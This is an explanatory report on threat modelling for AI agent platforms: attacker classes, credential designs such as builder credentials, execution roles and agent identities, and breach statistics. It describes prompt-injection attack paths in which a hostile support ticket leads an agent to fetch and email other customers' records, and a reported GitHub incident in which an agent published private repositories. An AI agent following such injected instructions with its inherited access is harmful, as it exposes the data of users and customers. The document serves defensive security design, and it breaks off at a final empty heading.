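# Threat modelling for AI agent platforms: insiders, compromised accounts and external attackers

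## What is an AI agent platform, and what does a threat model of one contain?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent platform is a cloud service on which customers build, host and run agents, such as Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore or Microsoft Copilot Studio. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) also lists Cloudflare and Databricks as sellers. The platform operator is the company that runs the platform, including its staff. Each customer gets a tenant, a separate share of machines that many customers use at once.

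An agent needs access to a company's data to be of much use to the company, so the platform also holds credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) for other systems. Those credentials make the platform a target. Threat modelling means working out who might attack such a system, what they would want and how they would get to it. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a system.

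### One support agent, from build to run

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to help with customer support. The agent should read each ticket, look the customer up in a database and reply by email.

One of the shop's developers writes the agent's instructions, picks a model and connects the three tools. Anyone at a customer organisation who creates, edits or publishes agents is a builder (Microsoft says "maker"). The credential that matters at this stage is the builder's own login, because anyone who signs in with it can rewrite the instructions. Colleagues with write access to the code can also rewrite them, and so, less visibly, can the publishers of any software packages the agent depends on.

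The builder also has to give the agent access to the database. A common shortcut is to put the password in an environment variable, a named value that the machine makes available to programs running on it. Passwords, API keys and other stored values that grant access are called secrets, and environment variables protect them poorly. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) set up a small test agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with secrets stored this way, and counted unsafe behaviour in all ten runs before adding a safeguard.

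The builder then deploys the agent by running a command that calls the platform's control plane, the functions that create, change and authorise agents, as opposed to the agents' own work. For example, AWS's *IAM Permissions* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and IAM is its permission system) lists creating, reading and updating a registry, a catalogue of agents and tools, among the registry's "control plane actions".

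The login that deploys an agent needs broad permissions. On AgentCore, according to AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, it must be able to create, update and delete the project's cloud resources, which can include creating new roles or passing existing ones to the agent. AWS publishes no single minimal policy for this, because the permissions depend on the project, and advises customers to limit broad deployment permissions to development and testing. The ready-made full-access policy also lets its holder request a token for any user identifier, without any check that the user has signed in. AWS tells customers whose applications have signed user tokens to deny that permission in production.

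Deployment also ties the agent to an execution role, the cloud identity whose permissions the agent uses while it runs. Google's equivalent is a service account. On AWS, a permissions policy lists what the role may do, and a trust policy lists who may take it on. AWS's template lets only the AgentCore service take on the role, and only for the customer's own account. The sample permissions policy mostly covers routine actions such as writing logs, but it also lets the agent call any foundation model on Amazon's Bedrock service and download any container image (a packaged program) from the account's store in that region. These are wildcard permissions, which cover every resource of a type instead of a named one. Anyone who can edit the role can change what the support agent is able to do without changing its code.

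When a ticket arrives, the platform starts the agent in a small virtual machine and assumes the execution role. Code inside the machine can get temporary credentials for the role by requesting them from a metadata service at a local address. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which dates from the service's preview period, warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can obtain the credentials this way. If a hostile ticket gets the agent to run a script, the script can use the role's privileges. AWS therefore advises that the role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent. That advice is awkward for a support agent, because anyone who can write a ticket can in effect invoke it, and strangers should have no access to the customer database.

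The role covers only Amazon's own services. The agent might hold an OAuth token for email, which is a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* distinguishes two ways of getting a token. In the client credentials grant, the agent authenticates as itself, without a user. In the authorization code grant, a person has to consent first, as the shop's support manager would before the agent could send from the manager's mailbox. The ticketing system might require an API key instead. One agent can hold all three kinds of credential, a mix that AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes. AgentCore keeps the tokens and keys in a vault, which AWS says releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it.

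An attacker can steer a running agent without changing its code, role or settings. In prompt injection, the attacker places text where the agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A customer's ticket can carry such text because the model reads the ticket directly and cannot reliably distinguish a complaint from an instruction. The attacker needs no credentials to send the ticket.

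### Assets, boundaries, paths and defences

A threat model of the shop's agent would list the assets, the attackers, the trust boundaries, the paths an attack can take and the defences along them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers can reach agents, covers roughly these parts.

A threat model starts with the assets because who attacks depends on what there is to gain. Customer data is the obvious asset. Secrets such as passwords and keys are also assets because they give access to other systems. Everything an attacker can reach from one compromised identity is called its blast radius, and if other applications share the support agent's database password, their records fall inside it. Paid access to AI models is valuable too. Criminals use stolen keys to run models or sell the access to others, which is called LLMjacking, and the shop gets the bill. The agent's ability to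 act is also an asset, because the support agent emails real customers from the shop's real address about orders they placed, and a fraudster would otherwise have to fake all of that.

Dehghantanha distinguishes outcomes from enablers. Stealing data, running up costs and committing fraud are outcomes. Gaining higher privileges or planting a backdoor is an enabler, which does no harm by itself but lets the attacker do more. Stealing a secret, such as a key, is usually an enabler too, so the theft can look harmless for a while.

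A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The support agent has two important ones. Ticket text crosses the first when it enters the model's context, the text the model works from. The model's output crosses the second when the platform turns it into a database query or an email. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" at the second boundary and checking all its output before anything runs. All other protections depend on the parts behind these boundaries: the model and its standing instructions, the software that runs the tools, the store of secrets and the index of company documents.

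An attack path links the crossings in order. For example, an attacker writes a ticket, the language model treats a sentence in it as an instruction, the database tool fetches other customers' records, and the mail tool sends them out. Drawing the path is useful because a defence at any one step stops the attack. A threat model should also state its assumptions about existing defences. Dehghantanha assumes some isolation around the tools, content filters that attackers can get past, and a well-meaning developer who is not a security specialist. The last assumption probably fits the furniture shop.

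Goel, who works at Microsoft, defines an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is a model, T is a set of tools, E is an execution environment and P is the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum for the task and spreads through the tools, especially when text from strangers influences what the tools do. For example, the support agent might need one customer's record for a task while P includes the whole table. This excess authority can exist even when every tool works as designed.

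### Insiders, compromised accounts and external attackers

An insider is someone who misuses or carelessly uses access that an organisation legitimately gave them. A compromised account is a legitimate account, token or key controlled by someone it was not meant for. An external attacker starts with only the access that any member of the public can get.

These standard labels describe two different things, where the attacker comes from and what access the attacker has. The table below separates them, with the furniture shop as the customer.

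| Where the attacker comes from | Holds only what the public can get | Holds access issued to them | Holds access issued to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own staff | A warehouse worker with no platform login writes a hostile ticket | **Insider:** a builder opens the whole database to the agent, from malice or haste | **Compromised account:** a colleague copies a builder's token |
| The platform operator or a supplier | A supplier puts hostile text on a product page that the agent reads | **Insider:** an operator's engineer looks into a tenant's data | **Compromised account:** a contractor uses an API key left in a log file |
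| Anywhere else | **External attacker:** a stranger sends a hostile ticket or exploits a software flaw | A former employee signs in to an account that nobody closed | **Compromised account:** a thief signs in with a builder's stolen token |

"Compromised account" takes up a whole column because it describes access, whatever the attacker's origin. Official definitions differ on former employees. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts anyone who "has or had" authorised access as an insider, which includes former employees. Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, the category scheme behind a widely read annual breach report, sorts by origin and puts former employees with the external actors. Anyone comparing counts of insider breaches has to know which definition each count used.

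CISA also divides insiders by state of mind into negligent, accidental and malicious. It treats contractors and vendors with some access as a separate type. Another type is insiders who collude with an outside criminal, and each such pair belongs in two cells of the table.

For permissions, the columns matter more than the rows, because a token looks the same to the control plane whether the builder or a thief sent it, and either can do whatever the token permits. The rows matter for prevention and detection, because background checks don't stop a thief abroad and a second login factor doesn't stop a builder with a grudge. The label "external" may describe only where an attack began, since attackers can move between columns. For example, a stranger who tricks the support agent into printing a database password starts in the left-hand column and finishes in the right-hand one.

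Some authors extend "insider" to include the agent itself. Goel writes that an enterprise agent with inherited credentials can "effectively act as an insider threat". Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, compare the agent to a "talented, corruptible employee" and report that Google DeepMind's plan for controlling AI treats agents as insider threats if their aims might differ from their developers'. NIST's glossary gives this usage some support, because its entry for *insider* refers to an "entity" inside the security perimeter, which could be software. CISA's definition covers only people. The AI material that CISA added to its insider guide in September 2026 is about AI as a means of manipulation and deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

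Treating an agent as an insider is a good design rule, since it leads builders to check what the agent proposes to do. But when an outsider hijacks the support agent through a ticket, calling the agent an insider wrongly classifies the outsider's attack as an insider one and directs the investigation at staff, so the word is more useful if reserved for people.

### Three lists of attackers

Recent papers differ considerably on which attackers to include. Dehghantanha lists five classes. An external attacker talks to the agent as any user would. A malicious content provider controls a web page or document that the agent may read, and doesn't need to interact with the agent directly. A supply-chain attacker plants code in a package, plugin or model. An insider or developer has direct access to the configuration, prompts and secrets. The fifth is an attacker who has taken over an outside service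 that the agent trusts, such as the mailbox it sends reports from. The survey deals mostly with insiders' honest mistakes, but notes that a hostile insider could switch off logging to prepare a later attack.

Wei and Xiong ignore origin and grade attackers purely by what they control:

- A1 controls only content that reaches the agent, such as a ticket.
- A2 also controls the descriptions from which the agent learns what its tools do.
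- A3 runs another agent that takes part in the same chain of work.
- A4 controls a service that carries out the agent's calls.
- A5 has tampered with the model itself, so that it plans maliciously.

The paper's theorems assume that the attacker, at any grade, controls neither the service that issues authority nor the code that checks it. The model therefore excludes a rogue administrator and a thief with an administrator's token.

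Bodea and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the cloud operator's host operating system, network, storage and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones). They also treat the cloud's control plane as untrusted, and they want to protect an agent from co-tenants (other customers on the same hardware) and from the agents it works with. Their system, Omega, runs agents on processors that shield memory from the machine's operator. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which are leaks through traces such as timing. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when Omega validated it.

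Omega would protect the furniture shop from a dishonest engineer at its cloud provider, but it would do much less against a thief who signs in as the shop's builder and registers a new version of the agent, which would presumably pass as legitimate. None of the three papers treats the stolen builder account as a separate class. Goel comes closest, with a scenario in which an attacker takes over an ordinary employee's account and asks a company-wide agent for source code. The agent uses the company's credentials, so it can fetch material the employee couldn't open directly, and the attack involves no software flaw.

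### Least privilege

Nearly every writer on the subject recommends a defence that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege, and compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule.

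Least privilege suits agents in one way, because they make many errors without an attacker's help, but it fits them badly in another. Wei and Xiong point out that it assumes someone knows in advance which permissions a job needs, while an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet made. In their example, an agent could draft a report locally from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly match the second plan are still too broad, because the first plan would produce the report without disclosing the records. The builder at the furniture shop has a simpler version of this problem. Nobody knows which customer will write next, so a role fixed at deployment has to be able to look up any of them.

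## Whose permissions does an agent use when it acts?

When the furniture shop's support agent looks up a customer, the database allows or refuses the request based on the account it comes from. That account could belong to the builder who made the agent or to the person talking to it (on-behalf-of access). It could also be an execution role that several agents share, or an agent identity, which is an account in the company's directory for that one agent. The choice determines how much a hijacked agent can reach and whose name appears in the logs.

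### The confused deputy problem

A program that holds permissions can use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. SYSX also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

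The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were the customer who ran it and its own permission for SYSX. The compiler had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply to each file. Its code was correct until someone later added the permission for SYSX.

Tymshare first let programs declare which authority they were using for each request. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions for things other than files needed separate treatment. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it.

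An agent is easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler took one file name from the customer, always in the same place, whereas a prompt injection can be anywhere in the text that an agent reads. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, adds that agents start other programs that their own safeguards do not observe, and act at machine speed without a person checking each step. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which an attacker posted a malicious issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent read it, opened its user's private repositories and published their contents. The agent held a single token for every repository the user could open, so the attacker could use all that access without stealing the token.

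### The builder's credentials

In Copilot Studio, a tool that uses the builder's credentials works like this:

1. The builder adds the tool, for example a database connector, and signs in to it with a personal account.
2. The platform keeps that connection with the agent.
3. Someone sends the agent a message, and the agent decides to use the tool.
4. The agent calls the database with the builder's credentials, and the database applies the builder's permissions, whoever is asking.

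Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on common mistakes in building agents warns that when an agent uses its maker's credentials, every user "inherits the maker's permissions". Users can therefore gain higher privileges without hacking anything. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security firm BeyondTrust, gives the example of a bot in the chat service Slack that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the bot uses its builder's Jira login, guest subcontractors who can open only a few Slack channels can query whatever the builder can see in Jira.

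The logs are also misleading, because the database receives the builder's credentials and lookups prompted by a colleague or a stranger would be logged under the builder's name. Ganesan lists this as a general failing of agents that use human credentials, since the service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

Builders choose this design because it saves them trouble. Duffy (2026), a builder posting on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, and thought it was enough for only the builder to have read-only access. Setting the tool to maker-provided credentials made this possible. The blog It Ain't Boring describes a tool that kept showing a prompt for a connection the builder had already made. After several failed attempts, the builder switched to maker-provided credentials and "it just worked".

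A better reason to use the builder's credentials is that an agent that starts when an email arrives has nobody to ask for a login. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* therefore describes maker-provided credentials as a requirement for such agents. The shop's support agent is one of them, because it starts when a ticket arrives. With the builder's credentials, it would work at any hour, but it would read the database as the builder and send its replies from a mailbox that the builder controls.

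Microsoft's guidance opens with almost the same agent. Someone in a support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to a company database of customer information, and lets people use it without signing in because it is only for internal use. Microsoft finds more than half of its ten listed risks in that agent, and notes that security teams rarely get any signal when a colleague creates one.

#### Is it the default?

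Much of the evidence about agent platforms comes from firms that sell security products. One of them, BeyondTrust, disagrees with Microsoft about whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. Microsoft's guidance describes the end user's credentials as the default, with an automatic warning for builders who switch to their own. BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio "often selects" the builder's credentials when a builder sets up a tool. In TechNadu's interview *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart went further and called the builder's credentials the platform's default.

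Microsoft's own guidance partly supports BeyondTrust, because it also calls author authentication "the default setting of certain tools". The default probably varies by tool. Builders can choose either kind of credential unless an administrator intervenes, because both are enabled by default, according to Microsoft's documentation for administrators.

According to that documentation, an administrator can also block maker-provided credentials for a whole environment, the unit in which Microsoft groups agents under common rules. Every tool of every agent there then switches to end-user credentials at once. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because each tool call now needs a person to sign in. The shop's support agent would also stop working.

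Microsoft has postponed the full release of this setting by almost a year. Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* reproduces a notice that gave the release date as 19 September 2025. A later notice, republished by itelio, moved the date to 30 October 2025, and another on the same site gave 25 August 2026. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), dates a preview to September 2025 and still listed the setting as in development in July 2026. Administrators can therefore already use the setting in preview, but it is unclear whether the full release came in August 2026 as planned. Microsoft is also working on a check that would stop builders from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials, according to its *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026).

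### On-behalf-of access

With on-behalf-of access, the agent acts with the permissions of the person using it. In Copilot Studio, when a request needs a tool, the agent shows a sign-in prompt for the service behind the tool. The user signs in with their own account, or the agent uses a session that is already open. The agent then makes the call under that user's identity, and the call fails if the user lacks permission. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, the agent prompts the user again whenever the access token expires, and users can withdraw their consent after the conversation.

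The main advantage is that nobody can use the agent to get data they couldn't open directly. In Goel's scenario, an attacker with an ordinary employee's account gets source code from a company-wide agent. That attack fails under this design because the agent has only that employee's access. The service's log also records who asked.

On-behalf-of access does not protect the user from instructions in text that other people wrote. If the shop's support manager asks the agent to summarise a hostile ticket, the agent reads a stranger's instructions while holding the manager's permissions. The GitHub attack worked this way, with the agent using access that its user legitimately had.

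Practical limits explain why builders avoid having agents act with the user's permissions. Copilot Studio supports user sign-in for tools in Microsoft Teams and on a customer's own website, but not in mobile apps or through Azure Bot Service channels. Many tools can't accept a user's permissions at all. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

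The design also fits the support agent poorly. A customer who emails the shop doesn't sign in and has no account in its database, so the agent has no user whose permissions it could use. The shop could have an employee open each ticket and run the agent. The agent could then look up any customer the employee can, and the log would name the employee, but tickets that arrived at night would wait until morning.

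### A shared execution role

An execution role doesn't belong to a person, and several agents can share one. Each agent presents the role's temporary credentials to the database or storage service, which checks the role's permissions, not those of the agent's builder or user.

This has clear advantages over a builder's login. The agent works unattended, holds no one's personal credentials, and keeps working if the builder leaves the company. Administrators have only one set of permissions to write and review, which is the main appeal of using the same role for several agents.

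The drawback of a shared role is that every agent gets all the permissions that any of them needs. Suppose the shop adds an agent that answers questions about stock and another that places orders with suppliers, and runs all three under one role. The role now has to cover customer records, stock levels and supplier accounts. The support agent can therefore place orders with suppliers, although no ticket should ever lead to one. If it does, the log records only that the role placed the order, unless the shop separately records which agent was running.

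Microsoft recommends against sharing identities in a case much like this one. Its guide to design patterns describes a retailer with separate agents for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. Each agent has its own identity, so that logs can attribute actions to the right agent and each can have different permissions. The guide accepts sharing where separate identities would have no benefit. For example, several running copies of the same agent can use one identity, and a company that wants an agent for every meeting or document should share identities and tell the sessions apart in its own software.

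### An identity for each agent

Organisations that use Microsoft's cloud keep their accounts in a directory called Microsoft Entra ID. Entra Agent ID adds accounts for agents and splits each one between two objects. The agent identity blueprint is a template that holds the credentials, such as a certificate, and the agent identities it creates hold the permissions. Microsoft specifies that an agent identity has no credentials of its own, and Compass Security, a security firm, tried to add some directly and could not.

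When an agent acts for itself, the two parts work together as follows, according to Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* and Compass Security's account:

1. The blueprint presents its credential to Entra and names the agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an exchange token for that agent identity.
3. The agent identity presents the exchange token and requests access to a particular service.
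4. Entra returns an access token that carries the agent identity's permissions.

The same system can combine an agent's identity with on-behalf-of access. The user signs in to an application, which passes the user's token to the blueprint. In step 3, the agent identity presents both the exchange token and the user's token. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, Entra checks that the user's token was meant for this blueprint, and that the exchange token belongs to the same blueprint and this agent. Graeber writes in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* that the resulting access is the intersection of the agent's permissions and the user's. If the support manager may issue refunds but the agent may only read orders, the agent cannot issue a refund on the manager's behalf.

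#### Why separate credentials from permissions?

The separation makes large numbers of agents easier to manage. Administrators can protect and replace credentials in one place, and disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from signing in, as Microsoft notes. Agents can also inherit a common set of permissions from their blueprint. Compass Security found that an agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal, the object that represents the blueprint in a given tenant. Inherited permissions do not appear on the agent identity, so a reviewer who looks only there will underestimate what the agent can do.

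The drawback of sharing a blueprint is that its credentials work for every agent made from it. Microsoft's design guide recommends separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams, so that a compromise in one group doesn't spread to the others. It also describes temporary identities, which a coordinating agent creates for one task and deletes afterwards. These limit a compromise to the length of the task, but creating them adds an unpredictable delay.

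#### Copilot Studio agents with identities

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio has created an agent identity for every new agent since 18 March 2026, except for customers that opted out. Simform, a software company, reports that customers have been unable to opt out since July. Microsoft owns the blueprint for these agents, and nobody at the customer, including administrators, can generate tokens with the identities.

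Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that having an identity does not change how a Copilot Studio agent authenticates. Agents outside Teams still reach their tools through the older connector system, so an agent can have its own entry in the directory and still query a database with its builder's login. Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules for where and how an account may sign in, covers these identities only when the agent runs in Teams.

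#### The support agent and its logs

If the shop built its support agent on Entra Agent ID, it could give the agent's identity permission to read customer records and nothing else in the database. Microsoft (2026) introduced a preview of this in May for Dataverse, its business database. Administrators map an agent identity to a database user, assign it security roles and track its actions in audit logs. The agent could also have a user account with a mailbox and answer customers from its own address. It would then work at night without any person's credentials, and the database log would record its actions under its own identity.

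The log would still not show which customer's ticket prompted a lookup, so the shop would need to record ticket numbers alongside the agent's actions. On-behalf-of access gives investigators more information. In a test in May 2026, Graeber had an agent send a suspicious email on behalf of Graeber's account, and the mail system's log listed both the agent's identifier and the user's name.

Interpreting such logs takes work. The mail log showed a Microsoft internet address, so Graeber had to match the event to a second log to find where the request originated. Microsoft also doesn't label sign-ins by type, so investigators have to infer from a combination of fields whether an agent was acting for itself or for a person.

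### What an attacker gains from each takeover

The designs differ most in what an attacker gets from a stolen user account, and least in what a stolen builder account is worth.

| Design | Attacker controls the agent | Attacker controls the builder's account | Attacker controls a user's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's credentials | The builder's access, through the agent's tools | The agent's settings and everything the builder can open directly | The builder's access, through ordinary requests to the agent |
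| On-behalf-of access | The access of each person who uses the agent | The agent's settings, and through them the access of people who use it later | Only what that user could already do |
| Shared execution role | Everything the role allows, including what other agents need | The same, through any agent that the builder can edit | Whatever the agent will do on request with the role's access |
| Agent identity acting for itself | That agent's own permissions | The same, and those of related agents if the builder also controls the blueprint | Whatever the agent will do on request with its own access |

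Only on-behalf-of access prevents a user from gaining permissions through the agent. In the other designs, the database checks the permissions of an account that may have more access than the person asking, so the agent has to recognise and refuse improper requests, which a language model can't do reliably.

A stolen builder account is serious under every design, because whoever can edit an agent can redirect it. With on-behalf-of access, the attacker at least has to wait for people to use the altered agent. But Microsoft's version of the flow allows refresh tokens, which let an agent keep working for a user in the background and would let an attacker do the same. Organisations that manage their own blueprints also have the blueprint owner's account to protect. Compass Security showed that an owner can add a credential to a blueprint and act as any of its agents.

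For the shop, an agent identity is probably the best of the four options, because it works unattended and gives access to less than a builder's login or a shared role would. But the identity can read every customer's record, so a hostile ticket could still turn the agent into a confused deputy. One remedy, based on Hardy's capabilities, is for the ticketing system to give the agent a token for only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket. The database would refuse requests for any other record. The shop would first have to verify who wrote each ticket, perhaps by having customers sign in on its website, because an email address is easy to fake.

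Ganesan proposes a more general version. A person signs a "mandate" that lists the services and actions an agent may use and when the permission expires. A separate program, which holds the agent's keys out of the model's reach, checks each request against the mandate before signing it. An agent could pass a narrower mandate to another agent but never a wider one. Ganesan has not yet fully implemented the design, and an attacker could still use a hostile ticket to make the agent misuse whatever the mandate allows.

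## How often do breaches begin with an insider, a stolen account or an outside exploit?

How a company divides its effort between defending against insiders, stolen accounts and outside attackers depends partly on how often each causes a breach. The largest counts of breaches cover organisations of every kind, and a much smaller count covers only AI platforms.

### The annual figures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. *M-Trends 2026* draws on investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* contains two counts for the second half of 2025, one of break-ins to customers' systems on Google Cloud and one of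 Mandiant's cases at any major provider of cloud services or online software (SaaS).

| Count | Sample | Software flaws | Stolen or weak credentials | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 22,345 breaches for insiders, about 20,000 for the rest | 31% (20% a year earlier) | 13% (22% a year earlier) | 12% (18% a year earlier) |
| Mandiant, all cases | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | 32% | 9% (16% a year earlier) | 6% (5% a year earlier) |
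| Google Cloud, customers' systems | A subset of activity, size not stated | 44.5% | 27.2% (47.1% six months earlier) | No separate category |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cloud cases | Not stated | 2% | 21% | 7% |

In both Verizon's and Mandiant's general counts, attackers got in through a software flaw in nearly a third of the breaches whose starting point was known. Stolen credentials and insiders each accounted for 6% to 13%. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials in Verizon's figures, and have been the most common starting point in Mandiant's cases for six years.

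Google Cloud's two counts cover the same six months, but software flaws account for 44.5% of the first and 2% of the second, probably because the victims differ. The first count includes attacks by opportunists who broke into customers' unpatched applications to mine cryptocurrency, sometimes within about 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. The second covers Mandiant's clients, and in 73% of those cases the intruders were after data. Few companies would hire investigators because of a coin miner on a forgotten server. Google Cloud also reports that the share in the first count rose steeply from 2.9% in the first half of 2025, but it gives the same 2.9% for one type of flaw alone, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

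Mandiant's cloud cases are probably the closer match for an agent platform, which attackers target mainly for its data and credentials. Google Cloud attributes 83% of these cases to "identity", a broad category that covers phishing by phone, email or other means (31%), stolen credentials (21%), access through another company (21%), malicious insiders (7%) and tampered software packages (3%). Phishing and access through another company often give the attacker a legitimate account or token too, so compromised accounts are much more common in these cases than the 21% for stolen credentials suggests.

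### What each count includes

The same event can fall under different headings depending on who counts it. Going by their published definitions, Verizon and Mandiant would probably classify six events at the furniture shop like this:

| Event | Verizon: who did it | Verizon: how it began | Mandiant: how it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief signs in with a builder's stolen token | External | Credential abuse | Stolen credentials |
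| A caller persuades the help desk to reset a builder's password | External | Pretexting | Voice phishing |
| A former builder signs in to an account that nobody closed | External | Credential abuse | Insider threat |
| A builder copies the customer list for a new employer | Internal | Left out | Insider threat |
| A builder puts the customer list on a public web page by mistake | Internal | Left out | Outside the count |
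| A stranger hides instructions for the agent in a ticket | External | No obvious category | No obvious category |

Verizon sorts attackers by origin, so its 12% figure for internal actors leaves out most attacks that use an insider's access. Its 13% figure for credential abuse also leaves out many of them, because it covers only the first known step of each breach. Counting credential abuse at any stage raises the share to 39%, the highest for any method Verizon tracks this way. The 39% figure is more useful for an agent platform, because an attacker who enters through a software flaw may then use a builder's token.

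Part of the fall in credential abuse, from 22% to 13%, comes from a change in Verizon's categories. This year Verizon added pretexting to its list of starting points for breaches. In pretexting, an attacker talks to the victim under a false identity, often by phone, and may persuade them to hand over a password. Under the previous year's categories, credential abuse would have fallen only to 16%.

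Verizon also leaves errors and misuse by staff out of its figures for how breaches began. The 12% for insiders and the 31% for software flaws are therefore shares of different totals and cannot meaningfully be added together.

Most of the insiders in Verizon's breach data meant no harm. Verizon counted 1,750 breaches that resulted from errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, and 766 in which insiders deliberately misused their access. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the deliberate cases. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. If that share holds for all 766, insiders with other motives, such as money or revenge, caused roughly 300 breaches, a little over 1% of all breaches in the data.

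Mandiant counts only malicious insiders, so its 6% is not directly comparable with Verizon's 12%. Most of these insiders were North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs, often under stolen identities, to earn money for their government. Others were employees or contractors who had sold their credentials to criminals. Mandiant attributes those breaches to the insider, even though an outsider broke in.

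Insider totals depend partly on whether they include former employees. Google Cloud describes a Google researcher's study of 1,002 malicious insider cases from US legal documents. The insider took data in 909 of them, and in 138 of those 909 the theft happened only after the person had left. Mandiant would count those 138 people as insiders, but Verizon would not.

The figures for third parties differ even more. Verizon finds third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, while Mandiant lists third-party compromise as the starting point of only 5%. Verizon includes breaches through flaws in suppliers' software, which account for most of the exploits it counts. Mandiant includes only cases in which an attacker broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another. If the shop lost customer data through a breach of the agent platform, Verizon and Mandiant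 would probably both call it a third-party breach, whether the attacker was an insider at the platform, used a stolen token or exploited a flaw.

A support ticket written to mislead an AI agent doesn't fit well into either Mandiant's or Verizon's categories. Mandiant's exploit category requires a flaw with a CVE identifier (a reference number in a public catalogue of software flaws), which a misleading sentence in a ticket doesn't normally have. Verizon's main starting points are software flaws, phishing, pretexting and credential abuse, but phishing means deceiving a person, not an AI agent. A low number of prompt injections in these reports would therefore be weak evidence that prompt injection is rare.

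### Insiders who go undetected

The internal share of breaches in Verizon's report fell from 18% in the 2025 edition to 12% in the 2026 edition, but the estimated number of internal breaches rose from roughly 2,200 to 2,700. These estimates apply each share to that edition's total. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, and the 2026 edition covers almost twice as many. Verizon says it has started collecting far more data in bulk on ransomware groups and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Outsiders carry out most of these attacks, so the internal share would shrink even if insiders' behaviour hadn't changed.

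The figures for small companies support the same conclusion. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) counts 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, nearly a third of the total, and attributes 100% of them to external actors. Staff at these firms probably leaked data too, but the public seems to learn of a small firm's breach mainly when a ransomware group publicises it, and not when an employee takes the customer list.

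Internal actors account for 44% of breaches in public administration, 11% in the information sector (probably the closest to AI platforms) and 1% in retail. The public administration figure is high partly because government offices send so much correspondence that some of it goes to the wrong people. Verizon also warns that reporting rules differ between industries. An organisation that must disclose every misdirected letter will look much worse than one that can handle it privately.

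Outsiders are often easier to notice than insiders because some announce themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that in 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. An insider who copies data has good reason to keep quiet, and uses access that looks normal in the logs. The North Korean IT workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases. Verizon notes that reviewing the recent activity of people who resign has exposed numerous breaches. Companies that don't do this presumably miss similar ones.

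Mandiant's sample is also biased because it contains only organisations that used its services. A company that catches an employee emailing files home is more likely to call its lawyers than an incident-response firm, so the published shares for insiders are probably too low. Nobody has a good way to estimate by how much. The bias matters less when comparing stolen credentials with software flaws, since outsiders are usually behind both.

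### The AI platform breaches of October and November 2026

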